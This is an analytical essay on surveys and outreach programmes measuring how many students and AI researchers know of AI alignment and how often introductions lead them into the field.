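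Interest in working on AI risk varied by subject and gender. Computer and data science students were more interested than other students (r = .26), which matters for recruitment because computer science students are the closest to having the necessary skills. Humanities students were less interested than others (r = −.15), and men were more interested than women (r = .16).

Sympathy for EA was only weakly related to students' views on AI. Agreement with EA correlated with finding the AI argument plausible at r = .15, which means that it accounted for about 2% of the variation in plausibility. Membership of the sympathetic group, at r = .08, accounted for less than 1%. Students who already knew EA found the AI argument no more plausible than students who did not. So although the 3,800 unreached students are potential supporters of EA, there is little reason to think that they would take up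 alignment much more readily than other students.

The survey's only measure of academic ability is students' scores on the SAT, the standardised test used in American university admissions. Students with higher scores were more likely to know EA (r = .17) but found the AI argument less plausible (r = −.13). The second relationship remained after Caviola and colleagues controlled for age and gender, but it is weak. A student who scored one standard deviation above average would be expected to rate the argument's plausibility only 0.13 standard deviations below average.

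Caviola and colleagues suggest that students with high SAT scores may be more critical in general and may resist radical views presented with little information. But a general reluctance to agree should also have reduced their agreement with EA and with the existential risk argument, and neither correlated with SAT scores. If the result is real, it probably has to do with AI in particular or with the two or three sentences students read about it. The scores were also self-reported. Still, the result fits poorly with the exposure explanation, because students with higher scores were already more likely to have heard of EA and slightly less likely to be persuaded about AI.

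Students gave high estimates of the risk of extinction this century, with a median of 15% and an average of 27.3%. These estimates are hard to trust because the students had just read the figure of one in six, or about 17%. Of the 51.3% of students who put the risk at 10% or more, 47.9% did not call reducing existential risk a global priority.

"Did not call it a priority" means a score below 5 on the question about the most important global problems. This includes students who chose the midpoint, so not all of the 47.9% rejected the idea. Still, a neutral answer would be strange from someone who believed there was a one-in-ten chance that everyone would die within the century. Many students may have repeated a number from the text without believing it, and others may have thought that nobody could do much about the risk. Caviola and colleagues left the reason open. In either case, stating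 a high probability of extinction did not lead these students to treat it as important.

Students said they would be somewhat more excited to join the EA community to improve the very long-term future (4.9 out of 7) than to reduce the risk of extinction (4.5). Reducing extreme poverty scored 5.1.

The AI results date from seven months before ChatGPT's release, and students' views may have changed considerably since then. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), about 40% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of American voters agreed with the same wording in July 2023. The NYU students rated the plausibility of an argument rather than this statement, so the results don't show how much opinion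 has changed.

### What students did

People often say that they agree with something or would do it, and then don't act accordingly. This attitude-behaviour gap was large at NYU:

| Stated interest | Share of students | Measured action |
|---|---|---|
| Signing up for an EA newsletter | 27.0% | 2.3% clicked the link |
| Reading a book about EA | 56.0% | 5.7% clicked a link for a free book |
| Changing career to do the most good | 42.9% | None |
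| Giving 10% of income to the most effective charities | 62.8% | None |

About 253 students said they wanted the newsletter, but 22 clicked the link to the sign-up website at the end of the survey. The Centre for Effective Altruism found only two new subscribers with NYU email addresses in that period, at most 0.2% of the sample. That count would miss any students who used a personal address, but at most 22 students could have signed up through the link, less than a tenth of those who had said yes.

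The most discouraging figure is the 17 people with NYU addresses who subscribed to the 80,000 Hours newsletter in the same period. The 5.7% who clicked for a free book is a respectable share, given that these students had just finished a 20-minute questionnaire and had already earned their $20. Clicking measured immediate interest, and some students may have looked up EA later.

These actions all take little effort, and the low numbers make the answers about more demanding ones difficult to believe. Caviola and colleagues called it completely implausible that 62.8% of students could imagine giving away a tenth of their income. The figure of 42.9% who could imagine changing career deserves the same scepticism, although that question came closest to measuring motivation.

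Students who scored higher on expansive altruism were slightly more likely to donate their $20 to GiveWell, an organisation that recommends effective charities, instead of taking the gift card (r = .11). Effectiveness-focus had no relationship with donating.

### Had the most active students already heard?

Most sympathetic students in the survey did not know EA, which suggests that wider outreach would find many more people like its current members. But the students most likely to act may already have heard of it, because curious and energetic students come across new ideas by themselves. The rest might agree with EA on a questionnaire and never do anything about it.

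A commenter on the survey proposed testing this objection with the click data. If it were right, students who clicked a link should have been much more likely to know EA than the average student. Caviola and colleagues replied that 115 students had clicked at least one link and that only 6.9% of them already knew EA, about the same as the 7.4% in the whole sample. Of the 22 who clicked the newsletter link, three (13.6%) already knew EA, but with so few people the higher rate could easily be chance.

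This counts against the objection, though not decisively. Students who already knew EA might have read the book or visited the website before, so they had less reason to click. That would lower their share among the clickers even if they were more active in general. The 6.9% is also only about eight of 115 students, so the true share could plausibly be from 4% to 13%. Clicking a link also takes far less initiative than changing career.

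The students' answers about careers support the objection more than their clicks do. Caviola and colleagues reported that 66.3% of the 83 sympathetic students (55 people) could imagine changing career to do the most good, and that 12 of those 55 already knew EA. Only 12 of the 83 knew EA, so all 12 must have said yes. Of the 71 who did not clearly know it, 43 (61%) said yes. A difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 200 times, but this comparison was picked out afterwards from a large survey because it was striking, so it deserves less confidence than that figure suggests. Students who knew EA may also have recognised the answer that its supporters would give.

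Agreement with EA also predicted stated intentions better among students who already knew about it. Its correlation with willingness to change career was r = .35 for those students and r = .11, a very weak relationship, for everyone else. For wanting the newsletter, the correlations were .51 and .22. Someone who has known about EA for a year and agrees with it has probably thought it over, while a student who has just read one page may only like the sound of it.

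Caviola and colleagues thought both explanations were plausible. Perhaps nobody has reached these students yet, or perhaps whatever kept them from finding EA also keeps them from getting involved. They might, for example, be less curious, less motivated, or in a worse position to act. The survey offers a little support for the idea that they are less curious. Students who recognised none of the thinkers and publications on a list, which ranged from Peter Singer to Ayn Rand, made up 38.6% of the sample and were less likely to know EA (r = −.19). They were only slightly less likely to agree with it once they had read about it (r = −.08), so wide reading is linked more strongly to hearing of EA than to agreeing with it.

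Unappealing outreach may also drive students away before they learn what EA is. The survey was not designed to test this, but only 1.9% of participants had attended an EA event at NYU, so bad experiences at events can't explain why so few students knew of EA. A poster or an acquaintance could still have put others off.

### Weaknesses and replication

The one-sided introduction probably raised agreement. Students read the case for EA without criticism or competing views, then answered questions from the people who had written it. Caviola and colleagues suggested that a future survey could include objections, to find out who still agrees after considering them. A short text could also understate eventual agreement, since some sceptical people change their minds after more thought, and a good researcher might well be one of them.

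Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes, is a bigger problem for the 8.8% figure. Every statement on both scales is worded so that agreement raises the score. A student who tends to agree would score higher on all four tests for sympathy, which are the two scales, the introduction and interest in learning more. The true share of sympathetic students could therefore be well below 8.8%. Statements worded in the opposite direction would have helped to detect such students.

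Many of the smaller results are also unreliable. Caviola and colleagues did not state their hypotheses in advance, and they tested many relationships, including differences among 43 possible majors. With 938 people, any correlation stronger than about .064 passes the usual test of statistical significance, which gives a false positive one time in twenty when no relationship exists. Correlations of .07 or .08 only just pass, so some of them are probably due to chance. The correlations with SAT scores are probably too strong to be due to chance, but they could still reflect a third factor that the survey did not measure.

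NYU may also be unlike other universities. Emma Abele of the Global Challenges Project, which worked with student EA groups, organised in-person surveys of about 100 people at each of several universities. In the initial results, 17% of respondents were familiar with EA at Stanford, 16% at Brown, 13% at the London School of Economics, 6% at the University of Chicago and 3% at Columbia. Samples of this size are too small to distinguish Stanford from Brown but large enough to distinguish Stanford from Columbia, which is in the same city as NYU. Familiarity seemed to match the amount of outreach at each university, which is some of the better evidence that outreach can raise exposure.

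Nobody appears to have published a replication, although Caviola and colleagues recommended running shorter versions at other universities and made their data and analysis public. Later surveys partly overlap with theirs. Rethink Priorities found in 2025 that 65–70% of American adults who were aware of EA viewed it positively, close to the 75% of NYU students familiar with EA who scored above the midpoint on agreement. But the NYU survey's main claim is about people who had not heard of EA. There also seems to be no published follow-up of the 83 sympathetic students, so we don't know how many later joined the movement or changed their plans.

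## Whether students and AI researchers know of alignment

Awareness of EA is only a stand-in for awareness of alignment. Several surveys ask about AI directly, but they measure different kinds of knowledge. A student may know:

- that some people think AI could cause a catastrophe
- what the alignment problem is, which means knowing roughly why a capable AI system might pursue aims that its developers never intended
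- that there is paid work on the problem, and that the student could do it

More students should have heard that AI might be dangerous than understand alignment, and fewer still should know that people are hired to work on it. A student can learn of the danger from a film or a headline, but understanding alignment takes a longer explanation. Even a whole lecture on alignment may not mention the jobs, and hardly anyone knows of the jobs without knowing roughly what the problem is.

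Exposure, as defined earlier, means understanding the alignment problem. Almost every poll of students and young people covers only the danger of AI, and the most detailed figures on how well people understand the problem come from surveys of AI researchers.

### What AI researchers know

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who had either taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about a tenth replied. Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, and the rest included about 100 doctoral students and about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

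Of the participants, 66.3% were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% worked on AI safety and 8.1% did something else. These percentages fit a total of 86 people, not 111, so about 25 participants probably skipped the question. That would mean only eight worked on AI safety, too few to compare reliably with everyone else. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. This would make researchers in general look better informed than they are.

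Participants rated how well they knew eight concepts, on a five-point scale from never having heard of a concept to knowing it well. Four of the concepts came from machine learning and four from AI safety:

- the AI alignment problem
- scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising and evaluating AI systems as they become more capable than people
- instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent systems with quite different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal
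- coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed

| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

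Field published the outer columns, and the middle one is the remainder.

Field's table shows that 21% of experts knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well and another 16% knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The true share is probably higher, because the results combine people who had never heard of the term with people who had heard of it but knew nothing more. The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" instrumental convergence, and the paper's discussion makes the same mistake with coherent extrapolated volition, giving 8% as the share who had heard of it.

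Field calls the gap in knowledge striking, but participants were more likely to know something about the alignment problem than about empirical risk minimisation, a basic principle of machine learning theory. The principle is to choose the model with the smallest average error on its training data. All participants knew at least a little about machine learning algorithms, but 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation. Among academics alone, however, 30% were unfamiliar with the alignment problem and 26% with empirical risk minimisation.

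Participants rated their own familiarity with the terms. Field did not ask them to explain the terms or include invented ones to detect over-claiming. Students at New York University over-claimed heavily when asked about EA. Researchers may over-claim less about their own subject, but the 47% figure for those who said they knew the alignment problem at least fairly well could still be too high.

Researchers can also know an argument without knowing its name, so a test of vocabulary can miss them. About half of the participants (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. This is close to the idea of instrumental convergence, a term that only 21% knew well or fairly well.

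At least two thirds of the researchers in Field's survey had heard of the alignment problem, compared with 39% of the AI researchers in a set of interviews from 2022. The samples are too different to measure a trend. But if a third of Field's participants knew no more than the problem's name, an even larger share of undergraduates in their subjects probably knew no more than that at the time.

### Whether unfamiliarity causes unconcern

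In Field's survey, 77% of participants (78% in the abstract) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This is weaker support for alignment work than it looks, partly because the statement didn't mention alignment, and some participants may have had weapons or misinformation in mind. Also, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. Artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about according to 42% of participants.

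The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with the safety concepts. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting its premises. If so, exposure would both tell people about the problem and make more of them agree that it matters.

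The correlation behind this suggestion is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated correlate at R = −.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Even if the correlation arose entirely because knowledge makes people more concerned, most lack of concern would have some other cause.

Some of the correlation must arise because people who worry about AI read about it more than people who find the subject silly. The safety researchers also strengthen the correlation, because they know the concepts from their work and chose that work partly out of concern. About 25 participants knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, probably including the eight safety researchers. Excluding those eight would narrow the gap between 15% and 41%.

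Field also ran an experiment that avoids this difficulty, by assigning participants at random to read one of four short texts:

- an excerpt on alignment by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook
- part of an essay by Bill Joy about the dangers of technology, mostly other than AI
- part of *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a vivid scenario of AI in the near future
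- a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither general intelligence nor existential risk, as a baseline

Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading an excerpt. Concern rose slightly, but the change could have been due to chance, and the Aschenbrenner scenario had about the same effect as the WIRED article. This is weak evidence against the idea that researchers are unconcerned only because they haven't heard the argument. The excerpts took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. With groups this small, Field could have detected only a large effect.

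A longer introduction had more effect on members of the public at Harvard in March 2026. They attended a talk by Nate Soares, who argues that advanced AI would probably cause human extinction, and a moderated conversation that included counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers 89 of them gave before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose by 12 percentage points among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, and none of them lowered their estimate. It rose by 3 points among the 32 who had already heard a great deal.

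So newcomers were the easiest to persuade, as Field's explanation would predict, but familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates before the talk. This could be a selection effect, since everyone there had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and uninformed people with no interest in AI would have stayed at home. Soares was also one of the study's two authors, and only 13 of the 89 were students. The study is decent evidence that a good introduction can persuade people who are already interested, but not about the larger number who aren't.

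Researchers can also know about existential risk and worry more about something else. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answers were very different from the existential warnings in the headlines. Answers to an open question like this show what researchers prioritize but not what they know, so someone who answers "misinformation" may still understand the alignment problem well.

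### Surveys of students and young adults

Of the student surveys, the 2024 Harvard one has the most direct question about extinction. About 40% of some 300 undergraduates called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Half were worried that AI would hurt their job prospects, and half that it would increase economic inequality. More than half wished that Harvard had more classes on the future impacts of AI. The extinction question presented the idea to students, so their answers can't show how many had come across it before, let alone how many could explain alignment.

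Technology students are the most obvious recruits, but there is little research on what they know about AI risk. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) examines which risks concern them and how this affects their willingness to adopt AI. It notes that earlier studies mostly looked at students in general or at why people adopt AI. It covers awareness of AI risk in general, but not whether students know of alignment research.

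Campus surveys often focus on how students use AI. The Tech (2025), the student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), surveyed more than 1,000 people there, including about 14.5% of all undergraduates. Of the undergraduates who responded, 46% reported using language models daily and 90% were somewhat or very concerned about relying on them too much. MIT students are probably among the most likely to know about alignment, but the published results cover study habits, coding and careers.

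National polls have larger samples but also focus on everyday effects. In the *Harvard Youth Poll* (Harvard Institute of Politics, 2025), 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. Among college students, 45% expected AI to take away more opportunities than it created for them, while 16% expected the opposite. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024.

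Young people have become much more negative about AI. Anadolu Agency's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports from the same Pew survey that, for 55% of adults under 30, concern about the spread of AI into everyday life outweighed excitement. The share had been 31% in 2021 and 39% in 2024. A Gallup survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, described in The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of, and angry about, artificial intelligence* (2026), found that 31% felt angry about AI, up nine points in a year, and 22% felt excited, down 14 points. A researcher at Gallup suspected that students who had just paid for a degree feared losing the career it was meant to lead to.

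Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026) comes closer to alignment because it listed superintelligence among the possible risks from AI. The March 2026 poll covered 3,429 registered voters, of whom 2,008 were aged 18 to 34. Both the young voters and the full sample worried most about misinformation and about people thinking less for themselves. Young voters put less emphasis on superintelligence than voters overall did, and far more on AI's effects on the environment. Respondents must have known some of the risks better than others, and some may not have chosen superintelligence because they had no clear idea what it meant.

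All of these national polls are American. Students in India or China, two large sources of machine learning researchers, may differ from American students in how much they know about alignment.

Another weakness of the polls as measures of knowledge is that people readily give opinions on subjects they know little about. In a CNBC/Generation Lab survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, reported in The Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names*, 35% trusted Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella to act responsibly on AI and 65% did not. Those figures total 100%, so there is no separate share for people who hadn't heard of him. The survey also found that 45% expected AI to hurt their careers and 10% expected it to help.

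### What the news coverage of 2026 changed

By September 2026, warnings about AI were prominent in the news. Current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic said that AI could kill everyone, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The total is 63%, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounds up to about two thirds.

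Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) similarly found that 38% of American adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. Only 2% gave no answer.

A majority of American voters were willing to express worry about extinction from AI three years before the coverage. In July 2023, 70% agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority. Quinnipiac asked a different question, and 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned. Because the questions differ, comparing the two figures can't reveal a small change in concern, but it does suggest that a very large one is unlikely.

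Quinnipiac found that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which was also little changed from March. Young adults had already turned against AI by Pew's June survey, before the September warnings.

Poll answers can't show how many people had already heard of the danger, because the question itself can introduce the idea. Still, after months of coverage, it would be surprising if many students at selective universities had never come across the claim that AI could be catastrophic. If students lack exposure in 2026, most of them don't understand the alignment problem or don't know about the jobs.

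Quinnipiac also found that 52% of adults worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing harm. Alignment concerns the second danger much more than the first. But respondents only had to pick between two descriptions, and many of those who chose agents may not be able to say why an agent would do harm or how to prevent it.

Hearing of the danger hasn't made many people treat it as important. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a national poll of 3,008 registered voters, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. The New York University survey found a similar but smaller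 gap between belief and priority.

This poll ended in early June, so attention may have risen since. Young people seemed no more preoccupied with AI in the spring. Yale's pollsters showed voters pairs of issues from a list of 30 and asked which mattered more to their vote. Voters chose the cost of living in 84% of its pairings and AI in 24%, which put AI near the bottom of the list. Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans' Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026) asked 2,018 people aged 18 to 29 to say in their own words which national issue concerned them most. AI is not among the published categories, some of which received only 1% of answers, though 11% of answers fell outside the named categories.

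That last question best shows what is on young people's minds, because it was the one that didn't mention AI. But it asked about national politics, and a student might think AI safety is a fascinating research problem and still name the economy as the country's most pressing issue.

### Who learns that the work exists

No published survey appears to measure whether students know they could work on alignment for a living. Polls about AI and jobs measure whether people expect AI to destroy jobs. A student who hears on the news that Anthropic employees are frightened of AI learns that some people with such worries work at AI companies, but probably not what those people do or how they got their jobs.

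Student groups are one of the main places where a student would learn of alignment. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, handed over its funding of most university AI safety groups to Kairos, an organisation that helps people enter the field. Kairos supported 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries in its autumn 2025 round. Groups without outside funding would add to the total.

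Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, count AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. They estimate that even among the top 30, about 200,000 students attend universities without one. Their list of priority universities without a group includes New York University. They have a reason to stress the shortage because they run a project to start more groups, but readers can check the universities they name.

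They also say the gap persists because a group usually forms only where a student already knows about AI safety, has heard that support is available, and is willing to organise one. Universities where few people know of the field are therefore the least likely to get a group that would tell students about it.

Very few students can know about a university's AI safety group even when it is active. Counts of universities and organisers don't include how many people attend, but the effective altruism group at New York University gives a rough idea. About 0.4% of students took part in it, and 1.9% of the survey's participants had been to one of its events. If AI safety groups reached the same shares at 51 universities averaging 20,000 students each, about 4,000 students would take part and about 19,000 would have attended an event.

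Those numbers are small compared with total enrolment, but most students aren't plausible candidates for technical alignment work. Suppose that a tenth of students study computer science or related subjects, and that only they attend AI safety groups. Then 4% of technical students at these universities would take part in a group and 19% would have been to an event. The real shares are probably lower, because groups also attract people from other subjects. A physics professor regularly attended one new group, which had first presented itself as a general discussion of AI's effects on society, because she wanted to learn about reducing bias in her research.

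Courses could reach more students than clubs do, particularly if they count towards a degree, but no complete count of university courses on AI safety seems to exist. The demand for more classes at Harvard suggests that there were too few courses to meet students' interest in 2024. Course titles would be an unreliable guide, because a module on "responsible AI" might cover privacy and discrimination but never mention alignment, while an ordinary machine learning course might spend two weeks on training models to follow human preferences without saying that the technique came partly out of alignment research.

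Attendance at student groups gives a low estimate of how many students know of alignment work, because students can also find it through online courses, newsletters, job advertisements or friends. Field's survey gives a high estimate. In it, 47% of researchers said they knew the alignment problem at least fairly well, so the share of technical undergraduates who know they could be paid to work on it is unlikely to be above half, even allowing for the publicity since then. At universities with a group, a plausible range is about 5% to 50%. The lower half of that range is more likely, because students can know of the problem without knowing that there are jobs working on it. Where there is no group, the share is probably lower.

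A short survey could narrow this range considerably. It would ask technical students whether they had heard of anyone doing paid research on alignment, and ask those who said yes to describe the work or name an employer. Researchers could judge the answers the way Rethink Priorities judged explanations of EA. The questions should come before any text about AI risk. The survey's title shouldn't mention AI, because that would make students who know the answer more likely to take part.

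## What happens after an introduction

Many people who work on alignment can name the book, friend or student group that introduced them to it. Their accounts can't show that the introduction led them into the field. Some of them would have found it anyway, and other people had the same introduction but chose other work. To measure the effect of exposure, researchers need to know how many people an introduction reached and how many of them would have taken up the work without it.

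### How people in the field first heard

The effective altruism (EA) movement regularly surveys its members. According to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, the 2024 survey had roughly 1,850 respondents. They could give one answer about where they had first heard of EA and several about what had been important in getting them involved.

| Source | First heard of EA there | Important for getting involved |
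|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 17.9% | 45% |
| 80,000 Hours | 15.8% | 59.2% |
| Astral Codex Ten, a blog | 8.4% | 25.4% |
| Local or university EA group | about 8% | 30.6% |

80,000 Hours also sent people to the survey, which inflates its share. Without those respondents, 11.5% first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours, and 53.2% found 80,000 Hours important for getting involved.

The survey team also sorted 1,196 written accounts of first contact. In 31.2% of them, someone was deliberately promoting EA, for example through an advertisement or a student group. In another 24%, the person came across something that people in the movement had made, such as a careers article. The other 44.8% first heard of EA without any direct outreach, for example from a friend or a newspaper, though the friend may well have heard of it through outreach.

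Among highly engaged members, 60.9% said that personal contact with others in the movement had been important, compared with 26.5% of less engaged members. Knowing people may make members more engaged. But highly engaged members also go to more events and meet more people, so the difference would exist even if contact had no effect.

Open Philanthropy's surveys are closer to alignment. In 2020 it surveyed about 200 people, most of whom worked on improving the long-term future or were interested in doing so. It mostly invited people its staff or advisers already knew. Half of the respondents had heard of EA or related ideas by age 20, and 27% by 18. Another person played some part in that first contact in 79 of 217 cases (36%). About 4% first heard of the ideas in a class, and all of those classes were in philosophy except one in computer science.

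In 2023 the same funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, asked 329 people to list the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by one of its grantmakers, reports that respondents listed university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), EA conferences (12%) and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky (11%), who argued early on that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Sixty per cent listed at least one programme or organisation that the funder supported.

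The grantmaker concludes that deliberate efforts to influence careers succeed often and predictably. The grantmaker acknowledges in the same essay that the survey found some respondents through organisations that do this kind of outreach, and that respondents may have thought of the funder's grantees because the funder was asking. The answers also mostly describe the years 2020 to 2022. The grantmaker believes that many more people came to AI safety through EA in those years, and that people now more often encounter it directly.

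The essay includes some personal histories, which the grantmaker admits to picking selectively. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, discovered the EA movement at 14 through Harry Potter fan fiction. At university he still expected to go into finance and thought AI safety "kind of weird and vague". A call with an 80,000 Hours adviser and a year of internships gave him a clearer idea of the jobs, though he nearly accepted an offer from a trading firm. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker in technical AI safety, believed in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but didn't know anyone was working on making it go well. Both had heard of the problem years before they changed their plans.

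### From routes to rates

A conversion rate is the share of people introduced to the ideas who later take a stated step, such as changing career:

conversion rate = people who took the step / people introduced

A survey of members counts only people who became members, so it can't show which sources convert the largest share of the people they introduce. In the 2024 survey, 80,000 Hours was the first contact for about twice as many members as EA groups were. As a hypothetical example, if 80,000 Hours had introduced 20 times as many people to EA, the groups' conversion rate would be ten times as high as its own, but if both had introduced the same number, 80,000 Hours would have twice the groups' rate.

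Even an accurate conversion rate can exaggerate what an introduction achieves, because some people would have taken the step anyway:

effect of the introduction = conversion rate − share who would have taken the step without it

If 30% of a course's students enter the field, and 25% would have done so without the course, the course adds five people for every hundred students. A course with only 6% of its students entering the field adds six per hundred if none of them would otherwise have entered.

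### Student groups and introductory courses

Many university EA groups offer an "introductory fellowship", a reading course with weekly discussions that usually lasts about eight weeks. *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships* describes it as an early or middle stage in how groups find and develop highly engaged members. One organiser estimated that 2–10% of starters engage with EA afterwards. Another estimate, which is an organiser's guess, is that under 5% make a high-impact career change.

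Much higher rates are possible when a group chooses its students carefully. One organiser ran a fellowship during the pandemic for 15 students, all chosen by application and interview. Of the 12 from Northeastern, Yale and McGill, ten went on to help run the EA group at their university. The organiser credited the selection process and the students' having a lot of free time and wanting company.

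The best follow-up of an introductory alignment course is of one that EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, ran in 2022. It offered places to 342 of 450 applicants. Of those 342, 18 (5%) already worked on AI safety, and by 2024, 123 (36%) did so roughly full-time. The organisers looked everyone up online as well as sending a survey, so the result doesn't depend entirely on who replied. They counted everyone offered a place because they had no reliable record of who attended.

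Of the 105 people who had newly entered the field, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in it. The other 20, about 6% of the 342 students, had other plans or hadn't thought about their careers, and the organisers believe most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. At £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20, which is cheap if the organisers are right.

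This 6% is the best available estimate of how often an introduction to alignment recruits someone new, but it could be too high or too low. Some of the 20 might have entered the field without the course, since they were curious enough to apply and ChatGPT came out later that year. The course may also have kept some of the other 85 from giving up. In either case, the rate would be lower for students who hadn't applied.

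BlueDot Impact, which now runs the courses, advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" and that it has more than 10,000 alumni. A quarter of all alumni would be over 2,500 people, in a field that BlueDot puts at "only a few thousand", so the 25% presumably describes a smaller group of graduates or includes jobs outside AI safety. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) criticises BlueDot for not saying what counts as an impactful role or how it calculated the figure. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run the alignment course, wrote in 2024 that "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic", and that organisers can therefore never know which steps the course caused.

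### Research programmes

Research programmes report that a much higher share of their participants go on to work in the field than introductory courses do, but they also select far more heavily. MATS, one of the best known, places about 120 fellows at a time with experienced researchers as mentors. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of the alumni who answered a survey were working on alignment or control, including independently.

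Only 72 alumni from the first four rounds answered, a response rate of 46%. That implies about 157 alumni in total, at least 56 of whom were in the field. If none of the non-respondents were, the true rate would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%. It is probably closer to 90% than to 36%, since alumni with good jobs on safety teams can also ignore surveys, but the survey alone isn't enough to confirm this.

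*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) reports a similar figure, 80%, for everyone who took part in MATS before 2025. A collection of more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships also gives about 80%, but its compiler later said that he had produced the numbers quickly and had judged by eye who worked in AI safety.

A 2025 survey of MATS alumni is less useful, partly because anyone who applies to MATS has already heard of alignment, so even a perfect placement rate would show almost nothing about the effect of exposure. The results for each round imply that about 95% of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation, but the accompanying summary gives "50–80%+". MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect. Asked how the programme had helped them, respondents named improvements in skill and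 in access to jobs: 32 cited research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference.

Thomas-Walters, a professional evaluator who was new to AI safety, checked 17 of these programmes, including MATS and BlueDot. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. In MATS's case, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated would probably have entered alignment research anyway.

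Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied that its main aim is to get strong people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. Alumni report some acceleration, with 10% saying that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. But these figures are participants' own guesses about what would have happened without the programme. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had made several detailed evaluations of MATS but never published them.

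Counting placements also ignores the possibility that, where jobs are scarce, an alumnus may take one that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled.

### Applicants just above and below the bar

Programmes could learn much more from the people they reject. Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, a method that economists often use to study grants and scholarships. It has three steps:

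1. Take the scores that a programme gave its applicants, and the score it required for admission.
2. Find out how many of the people just above and just below that bar were working full-time on AI safety 18 months later.
3. Compare the two shares. The applicants were almost equally promising, so a large difference probably comes from the programme.

This works only if a small difference in score is a weak predictor of an applicant's prospects. A senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers suggest that it is. When the researcher rated them again with hindsight, the average barely changed, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. The researcher had originally rated the two strongest performers "somewhat above average" and "below average".

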